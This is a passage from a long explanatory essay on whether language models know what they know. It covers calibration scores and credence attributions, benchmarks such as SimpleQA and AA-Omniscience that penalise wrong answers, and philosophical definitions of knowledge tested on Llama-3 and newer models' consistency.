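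The conjectures are an extreme case, partly because the model chose the problems itself. If its forecasts contain errors in both directions, keeping only the high ones will favour problems whose chances it overestimated. The forecasts were still informative, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model resolved 24% of the problems that it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 7% of the rest. If it had given every problem a 10.3% chance, its ECE would have been 0 and its Brier score would have improved from 0.351 to 0.093, but a mathematician could not have used the forecasts to choose a problem. Even the Brier score can therefore be better for uninformative forecasts than for informative but badly inflated ones.

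In other cases, a model's stated confidence is almost no help in judging whether an individual answer is correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had models guess which of several answers a teenager had written. Claude Fable 5 was 68% confident on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 88%, but neither model's confidence did much to predict whether it was right, and Gemini's was slightly higher when it was wrong. Stated confidence identified which model had answered far more reliably than it identified correct answers.

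### Whether the numbers report a credence

We normally call people overconfident when they are surer of things than they should be. Calling a model overconfident therefore seems to imply that it is sure of things to some degree. A degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 to 1, is called a credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims about researchers who attribute credences to models:

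1. The researchers generally mean it literally. They are expressing beliefs, which can be true or false, about what credences the model has.
2. It is at least plausible that models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive.
3. Even if models have credences, the techniques for measuring them may not track them, in which case the researchers' attributions are generally false.

Keeling and Street note that when researchers attribute confidence to models, they seem to be describing the models. The researchers also support these attributions with experiments, which suggests they think there is something to discover. Keeling and Street then consider two less literal readings of the attributions.

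"The model is 75% confident" might be shorthand for a probability the model assigns to the next token. But researchers attribute confidence in propositions, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and these are not about tokens. Another interpretation is that researchers are merely eliciting useful numbers from the model. Engineers could train a model to attach calibrated probabilities to its answers, and users could rely on them, whether or not they reflected any confidence the model had.

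Keeling and Street reply that this doesn't fit the researchers' stated aims. Kadavath and colleagues, for example, wanted to train honest models, which would have to report their confidence faithfully. Stephanie Lin and colleagues had warned that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person, and still be dishonest in a sense. The warning makes sense only if producing calibrated numbers is different from reporting one's own confidence.

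This is good evidence of what those researchers hoped to measure, but it doesn't show that a calibration test measures it. A developer who only wants to know which answers to check can treat the numbers as elicited outputs without attributing confidence to the model, and Keeling and Street acknowledge that some researchers may do this.

They don't discuss an expressivist reading, on which "the model is 90% sure" partly recommends treating the answer as 90% likely to be right. Researchers cite experiments to support such claims, but this doesn't rule out the expressivist reading, because people also give evidence for recommendations. Ordinary usage counts against it, however. "The model is 90% sure that Tanzania is south of Rwanda, but don't trust it" sounds fine, whereas "The model knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but don't trust it about that" sounds odd. So claims about a model's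 confidence seem more purely descriptive than claims about its knowledge.

**Whether models have credences.** Some economists treat credences as formal constructs that we can infer from an agent's choices. Keeling and Street use the term in a stronger sense, for a state that helps cause behaviour and is of the same kind as human confidence, though in a computer rather than a brain. They set aside models' statements about their own confidence, because training teaches models to imitate how people talk.

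They think the more promising argument is that credences, or degrees of confidence, would best explain what models can do. Some models can find their way around a simulated environment using text commands and then describe its layout. They might do this by having degrees of confidence about where things are, or by relying on statistical patterns in language. Researchers can also use probes to predict from a model's activations, better than chance, whether a statement is true, but this doesn't show that the model has beliefs. If a model had desires that happened to be stronger for true statements, a probe could use those to predict truth too. And a model could represent statements as true or false without representing degrees of confidence.

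The simplest technique is to ask the model how confident it is. Keeling and Street object that sampling involves chance, so the stated number is only one of several the model might have given and cannot directly show its credence. The objection is weaker than it may seem, since even a noisy thermometer provides some evidence of the temperature, and Keeling and Street grant that people's reports are noisy too.

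A second technique is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the model outputs "Burundi" 88 times in 100, we might infer that its credence is about 88%. But the count depends on settings that the user chooses. In the earlier example, changing the temperature moved the probability of "Burundi" between 73% and 98%, although the weights, where any credence would presumably be, stayed the same. The sampling method also affects the count. Top-p sampling chooses only from the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. If p is 0.8, "Burundi" is the only token in the set, so the model outputs it every time.

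Keeling and Street suggest avoiding this problem by using a temperature of 1 and top-p sampling with p = 1. These settings are not arbitrary, because developers normally use a temperature of 1 in training and p = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. But Keeling and Street point out that we would still need a reason to think that the frequency of an answer matches the model's credence.

Kadavath and colleagues tested a model that had received further training as a chatbot. It seemed very overconfident at the normal temperature of 1, but was fairly well calibrated on three different tests at 2.5. Whether the chatbot was overconfident therefore depends on which temperature reveals its credences. The calibration score can't show which temperature is right, because it would be circular to choose the one that makes the credences accurate and then conclude that the model has accurate credences.

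The third technique reads a credence directly from the probabilities of tokens. The difficulty is that credences concern propositions, and several tokens can express the same answer. Suppose we ask a model whether Burundi is south of Rwanda, and it assigns these probabilities to its first token (the numbers are invented):

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 50% |
| Sure | 10% |
| No | 20% |
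| Probably | 12% |
| Unrelated tokens | 8% |

The probability of "Yes" suggests a credence of 50%. Adding "Sure", a synonym here, raises it to 60%. If we count only affirmations and denials, it becomes 60/80, or 75%. But "Probably" also expresses an attitude to the question, and it isn't obvious how to combine a 12% chance of saying "probably" with a 60% chance of saying yes. The probabilities can also change if we reword the question. Kadavath and colleagues avoided much of the problem with synonyms by having models choose between lettered options, but their result with "none of the above" shows that the choice of options matters.

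### Newer evidence of an inner degree of confidence

Researchers have since found better evidence that something in models plays the role of a credence. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) reasoned that if a model has a degree of belief about something, a single number should explain its answers to many different questions. They tested this in three settings: deciding which patients to test for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each setting had 500 cases, and for each case they asked 16 questions, some requiring a probability and others a decision, such as whether to accept a bet at certain odds.

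They then used some of the answers to estimate one number per case and predicted the remaining answers from it. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where chance would be 50%. Weaker models were much less predictable. In the best models, a single stated probability did over 90% as well as the number estimated from all the other answers. This supports simply asking the model, which Keeling and Street had thought unreliable. But Smolin and Wilder say a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. The number they estimate is also closer to the economists' construct than to a state that causes behaviour.

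*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about causes. The researchers measured models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with the option of not answering. Models tended to decline the questions on which their confidence had been low. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers then compared activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Adding the difference to the model's activations made it decline less often, and subtracting the difference made it decline more often.

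This seems to show that confidence affects what the model does. But the researchers defined high confidence partly by a low probability of choosing not to answer, so the pattern they added might have acted directly on the decision to decline rather than through anything like confidence in an answer.

If a model has an inner degree of confidence, it may differ from the number the model states. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence and token probabilities each captured only part of the confidence information in the model's activations. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the pattern of activity that tracks whether an answer is accurate is almost unrelated to the pattern that tracks the model's stated confidence. Suppose the first pattern indicates a 60% chance that an answer is right, but the model's stated confidence is 90%. The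 calibration score would be the same whether we say that the model's inner confidence is 60% and it misreports it, or that its inner confidence is 90% and it ignores information it has.

### What the test assumes

To calculate any of these scores, a tester needs to know which answers are right and what number goes with each. The source of the numbers doesn't matter. A separate program could attach 80% to short questions and 40% to long ones, and the ECE of its numbers would still be well defined. So the test requires facts about the subject of the questions, such as geography, but not that the model has credences or that there are epistemic facts.

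Credences come in when people interpret the scores. For instance, ffrench-Constant and colleagues favour the Brier score because it rewards a model for reporting its true belief. If a model's credence is c and it states q, the Brier score it should expect is

c(1 − q)² + (1 − c)q² = (q − c)² + c(1 − c),

which is lowest when q = c. This argument is about honesty, so it needs a credence to be honest about. But if we let c be the share of such answers that are in fact right, the same formula shows that the score rewards numbers that match the frequencies, and then it needs no credence. As ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge, stated probabilities may partly reflect how a model follows instructions.

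Saying that a model is 90% sure describes its state, but leaves open whether it ought to be that sure or whether it knows, so even a credence would not be an epistemic fact. An expressivist about knowledge can therefore agree with Keeling and Street that there may be a literal fact about a model's credences. It would be what Kappel calls an epistemically relevant fact.

The phrase "know what they know" goes further. Kadavath and colleagues use the second "know" to mean that the model's sampled answers are right, which is less than most philosophers require. Owain Evans pointed out to them that a model picking numbers at random when asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three quarters of the time, and so will seem to have a 75% chance of knowing. The model that learned about Burundi from a mistaken table would also count as knowing. Realists and expressivists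 can both accept "know" in this sense as a label for a measurable success rate.

Kadavath and colleagues write that a model that gives calibrated answers about whether it knows things "must know something about what it knows". The first "know" in that phrase is harder to treat as a label. The model that always gives 55% shows that the claim doesn't follow from calibration alone, unless the "something" is just the model's overall success rate. If a model's confidence also separates its right answers from its wrong ones, as P(IK) did on trivia, the evidence supports saying that it predicts its own success fairly well. Realists and expressivists dispute whether those predictions amount to knowledge.

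A realist who is also a process reliabilist will say that the model knows what it knows if its predictions come from a reliable enough process. Calibration and AUROC are evidence about that process. But the realist needs to say which class of questions is relevant, which is the generality problem again. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was almost exactly right for portraits and 16 points too high for questions about documents, so an average over both would depend on how many of each the tester included. An internalist would also ask what the predictions are based on. If they only reflect how hard a question looks, the model has a good rule of thumb about questions but perhaps no knowledge of itself.

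On the expressivist's reading, a developer who says that a model knows what it knows is partly endorsing a policy of letting the model's confidence decide which answers to check. As in the earlier example of the $2 check, whether the policy is a good one depends partly on the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs $15. When the model in the first example gives 90% confidence, skipping the check appears to cost 0.1 × $15 = $1.50 on average, so the developer skips it. But 20% of those answers are wrong, so skipping the check costs $3 on average, which is more than the check itself. If a wrong answer cost only $5, skipping the check would cost $1 on average, and the developer would be right to skip it despite the model's overconfidence. Two developers with different costs could therefore accept the same test results and disagree about whether the model knows what it knows.

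A quasi-realist can accept this account of what the developers are doing and still say that one of them is mistaken. Someone who credits the 55% model with knowing which answers it knows is mistaken, whatever anyone thinks, because the model's confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. As with other numerical thresholds, the quasi-realist may be less willing to say that there is a fact about how high the AUROC must be. The forecasts about conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.71, were good enough to help a mathematician choose what to work on first, but not good enough to establish that a problem would be solved.

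## Factual benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

In a calibration test, the model attaches a number to every answer. In everyday use, it more often has to choose between answering and abstaining, which means saying that it doesn't know. Some factual benchmarks test this choice by treating a wrong answer as worse than no answer. OpenAI released the best-known one, SimpleQA, in 2024. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, released AA-Omniscience in 2025.

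### Choosing the questions and grading the answers

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions written by human trainers, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time, and the trainer had to link to a web page that supported it. A second trainer then answered independently, and the question was kept only if the two answers matched. The trainers also kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. Because of this last filter, the score, like that of *Humanity's Last Exam*, is a poor guide to how often a model is right about ordinary questions.

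Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer a sample of 1,000 questions and found faults in about 3% of the questions. Reputable sources disagreed, for example, about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) introduced a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions because the original had wrong reference answers and an unbalanced mix of questions.

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used an automated agent built on GPT-5 to write 6,000 harder questions from authoritative sources. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000. Artificial Analysis says it left out the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published.

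Neither benchmark establishes that a fact was in the model's training data. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test that comes closer, because every question must have an answer that Wikipedia supports, and models have very likely trained on Wikipedia. A wrong answer on that test is more likely to mean that the model failed to recall the fact than that the fact was missing from its training data.

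On both SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, another language model compares each reply with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. AA-Omniscience adds a fourth grade, partially correct, for replies at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the answer is 24.8.

Hedged replies are harder to grade. Under SimpleQA's instructions, a reply is correct if it contains the right answer and nothing that contradicts it, even if the model adds that it isn't sure. Radford's Albert, who thinks he is guessing when he says that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, would be marked correct. AA-Omniscience's instructions include an example question about who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in epistemology (Carl Ginet). If a model replies that it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Ginet, the grade is "not attempted". SimpleQA's grader would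 probably mark the same reply wrong, since lists of alternatives aren't allowed under its instructions. Benchmark developers have to decide how firmly a model must commit to an answer for it to count.

### How the scores work

Suppose that two models face the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 40. With *c* for right answers, *i* for wrong ones, *n* for abstentions and *N* for the total, the usual scores are:

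| Score | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c/N | 60% | 50% |
| Correct given attempted | c/(c + i) | 60% | 83% |
| F-score | 2c/(2c + 2i + n) | 60% | 62.5% |
| Hallucination rate | i/(i + n) | 100% | 20% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i)/N | 20 | 40 |

SimpleQA's single-number score is the F-score, the harmonic mean of the two measures above it in the table. AA-Omniscience uses the net score and the hallucination rate, and groups partially correct answers with abstentions.

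Wei and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the F-score, which Adam Kalai had pointed out to them. A model can always raise its expected score by guessing when it has at least an even chance of being right, and a much lower chance is often enough. Compared with abstaining, answering a question with probability *q* of being right adds 2*q* on average to the F-score's numerator and 1 to its denominator. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever *q* is more than half the model's current F-score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38%, so it would have gained on average from any guess with better than a 19% chance of being right.

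The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, which makes it easy to misread. A model that answered every question and got 99 out of 100 right would have a rate of 100%. When Jackson and colleagues launched the benchmark, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 had 39% and 81%. So Haiku gave wrong answers to about 22% of all the questions, and GPT-5 to about 49%. Leaving partially correct answers aside, Haiku was right 42% of the time when it answered, and GPT-5 44%. Someone reading an answer from either model would therefore have had about the same reason to trust it, despite the large difference in hallucination rates.

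### When answering pays

The net score takes away as much for a wrong answer as it gives for a right one. More generally, a test could give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*k* for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score from answering is

q − (1 − q)k,

which is more than 0 when q > k/(1 + k). With no penalty, it pays to answer whenever there is any chance of being right. A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

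The penalty can also decide which model comes first. Model A scores 60 − 40*k* and model B scores 50 − 10*k*, so A leads until *k* reaches 1/3, and B leads above that. If A and B give the same answers to the 60 questions that B attempts, their scores differ only because of the 40 that B declines. A gets 10 of those right and 30 wrong, a success rate of 25%, and answers with a 25% chance of being right break even at a penalty of 1/3.

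A and B could be the same model at two settings, as in the earlier illustration of Field's view. The difference in scores would then come entirely from the model's policy about when to answer.

The ranking of real models can also change when wrong answers are penalised. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong. GPT-4o had the better F-score, but Claude scores higher with any penalty above about 0.38 points per wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, all eight models that Wei and colleagues tested would have scored below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them.

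### Results in late 2026

Models have improved a great deal since AA-Omniscience launched, when the best net score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with 67, even though most models score lower on that version's questions.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the second-highest accuracy of any model, so its chance of giving a wrong answer is well below 59%. Gemini 4 Argon and, at medium reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

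The next table adds the scores that four models would get with a penalty of 9. The figures for the three models other than Fable come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Some percentages are approximate because they follow from rounded published scores, and the last column is rounded to the nearest 5.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right when it answers | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 9 |
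|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max effort) | 79% | 12% | 87% | 67 | −30 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 93% | 54 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 79% | 48 | −90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 96% | 46 | 30 |

Gemini 4 Carbon overtakes Fable at a penalty of roughly 3, and Argon overtakes Carbon at roughly 4. Argon moves from last at a penalty of 1 to first at a penalty of 9. Fable's figures imply a hallucination rate of about 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. Fable leads at lower penalties because it answers so many questions correctly that few are left to get wrong.

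The last column may be unfair to the Claude models, however. Artificial Analysis didn't tell any model that it would lose 9 points for a wrong answer, and Fable might have abstained more often if it had been told.

### Whether benchmarks teach models to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None gave the right title or year. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers train language models would produce errors even if the training text contained none. A dissertation title can't be worked out from other facts, so a model that hasn't memorised it can at best produce a plausible one.

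Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. But developers compare their models on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Here *k* is 0, so any guess is worth making. If two models hold the same information and only one guesses, the one that guesses will tend to score higher, which gives developers a reason to prefer it.

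Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target in each question. A tester might instruct the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a wrong answer loses 9 points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For a target *t*, the penalty for a wrong answer is *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Testers could then ask the same questions with several targets and see whether the model declines more of them as the target rises.

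Google's recent models illustrate the incentive. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon had the lowest hallucination rate of the leading models on the original version of AA-Omniscience, at 15%, but its accuracy was 50%, five points below that of the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a leaderboard that showed only accuracy, Argon would have looked like a step backwards. Developers have other reasons to train models that answer, so this doesn't show that benchmarks cause models to guess. Customers may prefer a plausible reply to an admission of ignorance, and changing the benchmarks would not alter that. But developers can evidently change how much their models guess. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate of GPT models fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra.

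Jackson and colleagues accept the diagnosis but adopt only part of the remedy. They tell the model in the prompt that admitting it doesn't know is better than answering wrongly, but not how much better. A model that took this to mean "answer only if you are 90% sure" would decline a question it had a 70% chance of getting right, and give up an expected 0.4 points. Some of the difference between Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore come from how strictly they interpret the instruction.

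*Innovation* (2026) points out another difficulty in the mathematical work behind these arguments, which is that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala has no notion of truth apart from the documents a model learns from. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. So a model that learned from the mistaken table of neighbours that the Democratic Republic of the Congo is south of Uganda would not be hallucinating when it repeated this, though a benchmark with an accurate answer key would mark it wrong. The framework may be useful for studying how models go beyond their training text, but it can't replace the requirement that knowledge be true.

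### What fixes the penalty

Even when the question states the penalty, somebody has to choose its size. Wei and colleagues call the choice "somewhat arbitrary" and leave it to whoever uses the score. Jackson and colleagues chose 1 because it equals the reward for a right answer. They also considered 0.5, because with a penalty of 1 a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth of the 36 they tested. That ranking may look like a flaw in the score, but it could also be correct, since the models ranked below it gave more wrong answers than right ones.

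Artificial Analysis weighs errors differently in its overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the Index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Under this weighting, a model can score slightly lower by getting one more question right. Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 79 of every 100 questions right and 12 wrong, which contributes 0.1 × 79 + 0.05 × (100 − 57.1) = 10.04 points. If it correctly answered one of the questions it abstains on, its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 (57.1%) to 12/20 (60%), and its contribution would fall to 0.1 × 80 + 0.05 × 40 = 10 points.

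A penalty is easier to choose for a particular user. In the earlier example, a check cost $2 and always caught a mistake. If the user checks whenever the model abstains, a right answer saves $2, while a wrong answer that costs $10 leaves the user $8 worse off than checking would have. The penalty is therefore 8/2 = 4, and the user wants the model to answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. If a wrong answer costs $100, the penalty is 98/2 = 49 and the threshold is 98%. Artificial Analysis's penalty of 1 would suit someone for whom a mistake costs $4, twice as much as a check.

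Field can accept all of this, because he denies only that, apart from people's goals, there is a fact about how to weigh reliability against power. The history of these benchmarks fits his view quite well, since researchers have defended their penalties as convenient or suited to some use, without claiming to have discovered the right one.

A realist can answer that the stakes vary between users but what the model knows does not. Suppose one person asks a model for the capital of Chad to finish a crossword, and another asks to book a medical flight. The second person has more reason to check the answer. But the model is the same in both cases, so most realists, except those who think knowledge depends on the stakes, would say that it knows the answer in both or in neither. On this view, the penalty reflects the user's stakes, and a net score measures how useful a model's answers are rather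 than how much it knows.

This reply explains why raising the penalty from 1 to 9 doesn't seem to change what Claude Fable 5.2 knows, although its score falls by almost 100 points. But a realist using the test to find out what a model knows still needs a reliability threshold. Someone who thinks knowing requires 95% reliability could set the penalty at 19 for every model, but would then have to explain why 95% is the right threshold. The realist could instead judge knowledge by how the model reached its answer, but the benchmark gives one point for any right answer, however the model reached it.

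Realists and expressivists can agree on the reference answers, on how many answers were right, wrong or withheld, and on how confident a system must be for answering to be worthwhile under a given penalty. These are either what Kappel calls epistemically relevant facts or arithmetic. A developer who publishes the counts and the exact instructions lets readers apply their own penalty instead of the one built into a single net score.

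Gemini 4 Argon gets 96% of its answers right, about the same as the model that Ana and Bill argued over. Ana's standard of 90% corresponds to a penalty of 9, at which Argon scores about 30. Bill's standard of 99% corresponds to a penalty of 99, at which Argon scores far below zero, lower than a model that refused every question.

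## One model, one fact and five definitions of knowledge

Ana and Bill disagree about how reliable a model must be to know something. People can also disagree about what else knowing requires, such as whether the model must be able to justify its answer. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) takes five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and works out how to test a language model against them. It then tests whether Llama-3-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, knows that platypuses are mammals. The model failed one definition and passed others.

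### The definitions and their tests

Many researchers had followed a 2019 paper by Petroni and colleagues, which counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly completed a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". But a model might answer "Berlin" there and "Hamburg" when the sentence is worded differently. Fierro and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of belief. A model believes a statement p if its confidence in p is high compared with the alternatives. It believes+ p if it also believes everything that follows logically from p and believes nothing that implies p is false.

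| Name | A model knows p if and only if | Philosopher cited | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| tb-knowledge (true belief) | p is true and the model believes+ p | Crispin Sartwell | Check its confidence in p, in what follows from p and in what conflicts with p |
| j-knowledge (justified) | p is true, the model believes p, and the model or its inference is partly interpretable | Robert Nozick | Check its confidence in p, then trace p to training data or to sound reasoning |
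| g-knowledge (sui generis, "of its own kind") | the model's "knowledge bank" includes p | Timothy Williamson | None recommended |
| v-knowledge (virtue) | p is true, the model believes p, and only truthfulness motivates the belief | Linda Zagzebski | Show that p comes from data that the model can tell is reliable |
| p-knowledge (predictive) | the model probably tb-knows both p and the relevant consequences of p | J. L. Austin | As for tb-knowledge, but check only relevant consequences and allow some failures |

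Sartwell thought that true belief was enough for knowledge because a belief, unlike a guess, belongs to a system of related beliefs. Zagzebski wanted her definition to exclude luck. In one of her examples, a judge follows an impeccable procedure but convicts the wrong man because the evidence is misleading. Someone then secretly swaps the convicted man for the real killer, so the right man is sentenced, but not because of the judge's virtues. The model that learned about Burundi from a mistaken table is right by a similar accident. Fierro and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to test a model for intellectual virtue, though it might help to distinguish the mechanism for recalling a fact from the one for guessing.

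One suggested threshold for p-knowledge is that the model should have more than a 95% chance of believing what follows from p. If a tester checked 40 relevant consequences, the model could miss one (97.5%) but not two (exactly 95%).

### Whether Llama-3 knows that platypuses are mammals

Fierro and colleagues told Llama-3 to aim to be truthful and always took its likeliest token. It said that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur and that they lay eggs. Asked whether mammals lay eggs, it said no. Its answers seem to commit it to this argument:

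1. Mammals do not lay eggs.
2. Platypuses lay eggs.
3. Therefore platypuses are not mammals.

Llama-3 accepts both premises, so its beliefs imply that platypuses are not mammals. Fierro and colleagues conclude that it does not tb-know that platypuses are mammals. They say that it does p-know this, because what it believes about mammals and eggs is true most of the time. To test j-knowledge, they asked it to explain step by step whether platypuses are mammals. It mentioned warm blood, fur and milk, and they counted this as a justification. They didn't test v-knowledge, and they advise against using g-knowledge because, on its simplest reading, a model g-knows whatever it says.

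The failure on tb-knowledge may come from the wording of one question. The argument is valid only if the first premise means that no mammal lays eggs. But "mammals do not lay eggs" can also be a generic, a general statement that allows exceptions. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "Birds fly", which people accept even though they know that ostriches are birds that do not fly. Llama-3's step-by-step explanation described monotremes, the group that includes platypuses, as mammals that lay eggs. Asking "Do any mammals lay eggs?" would have been a fairer test.

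The pass on j-knowledge was generous, because Llama-3's explanation falsely said that a platypus's fur is not very visible and that some reptiles have venomous spurs. These mistakes don't affect the conclusion, but a tester who required every step to be correct would have failed the model. Llama-3 also gave the explanation in reply to a separate prompt, so it is unclear whether the explanation has anything to do with why the model says yes when asked directly.

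### What Nozick and Williamson wrote

Two of the definitions differ from those of the philosophers they cite. Nozick (1981) did not define knowledge as justified true belief, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nozick, Robert (1938–2002)* (1998) contrasts his theory with that definition. Fierro and colleagues also say that Gettier challenged Nozick's definition in 1963, but Nozick didn't publish his theory until 1981.

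Nozick's own theory would lead to a different test. His sensitivity condition requires that Llama-3 wouldn't call platypuses mammals if they weren't, which is hard to apply if being a mammal is part of what it is to be a platypus. More would then depend on his fourth condition, and so on whether Llama-3 gave the same answer when the question was reworded. On Nozick's theory, someone can also know a fact without knowing what follows from it. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief*, which draws on Nozick, avoids this result by requiring that your reasons for a belief would be absent if the belief were false. Llama-3 would do well on this version if its reasons really were that platypuses have fur and produce milk.

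*Williamson on Luminosity and Contextualism* (Brown, 2005) describes Williamson's account as invariantist, but Fierro and colleagues call it relativist and say that it makes truth relative to the agent. The paper they cite, *Knowledge, context, and the agent's point of view*, introduces relativism as a view that other people hold. G-knowledge keeps Williamson's idea that knowledge has no simpler parts but drops his requirement that what we know be true, so if Llama-3 g-knows whatever it says, it g-knows the false claim that some reptiles have venomous spurs.

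These departures don't invalidate the tests, which one could use under other names. But rejecting g-knowledge isn't a reason to reject Williamson's theory, and passing the test for j-knowledge doesn't show that a model knows anything by Nozick's standards.

### Consistency in newer models

Newer models still give inconsistent answers. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tested models on 350 questions and four reformulations of each, most of them logically equivalent to the original. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 98.9% of the original questions right, but it got all five versions right for only 86.6% of them. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini had the same accuracy on the originals but got all five versions right only 60.3% of the time. Part of the gap arises because five versions give a model more chances to make a mistake than one. If a model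 had a 97% chance of answering each version correctly and its errors were independent, it would get all five right about 86% of the time.

One set of questions stacked negations, for example by asking whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals. GPT-5.4 got all five versions right for only half of this set, but for 94% when it reasoned at length before answering. That suggests it knew the facts but had trouble with the negations. On questions about "all" and "some", reasoning lowered the share from 92% to 20% because the model kept answering "Cannot be determined" when it should have given an answer, which is a different fault from contradicting itself.

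In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer only 48% of the time on average when the question was negated, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 60%. A consistent model wouldn't name the same person when asked who wrote a book and who did not write it.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded factual and mathematical questions without changing their meaning. They tested 13 models, including Llama-3-8B, and eliminated random variation in the answers. Rewording lowered GPT-4.1's average accuracy on SimpleQA only from 38.3% to 37.4%. But an average can stay nearly the same while individual grades change in both directions. In the worst case, a model's answers received conflicting grades within 47% of the sets of reworded questions.

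Faghih and colleagues use two measures. One is the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one wording, which they treat as an upper limit on its latent knowledge. The other is the share it gets right in every wording. Lucky guesses can raise the first score. A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly on each of ten wordings would get at least one right 65% of the time, if its guesses were independent. The second measure is closer to Nozick's fourth condition, but a model could fail a question by misreading one awkward sentence.

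Stability is nevertheless a useful sign that an answer is correct. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put an irrelevant sentence before each question, such as a remark about when artists release records, and measured how much the answers changed. On SimpleQA, stability separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.82 across 16 models, while the models' stated confidence did no better than chance. *Latent Coherence* (2026) also found that persistent violations of a basic law of probability were a sign of error. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the seven leading models it tested. Still, a model that had learned a mistake thoroughly could repeat it however the question was worded.

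These results make the all-or-nothing standard of belief+ look impractical. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, propose a matter of degree instead. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then less stable. To measure this, they use a probe to estimate how strongly the model supports P given each other statement x that it does not disbelieve:

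stability of P = (number of x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of x)

Here t is the lowest level of support among the statements that the probe classifies as beliefs. If P stays above t for 44 out of 50 other statements, its stability is 0.88. That was the typical average for beliefs about where cities are, compared with 0.71 for beliefs about what medicines treat. Dies and colleagues also challenged the models in conversation. Among beliefs with equal support, the less stable ones shifted more in 83% of the combinations of model and subject. So stability helps predict these shifts in a way that support alone does not, but it doesn't establish how much stability knowledge requires.

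### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents imagined that a scientist had proved that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated five statements about what it means to know this. They also answered general questions about knowledge in machines.
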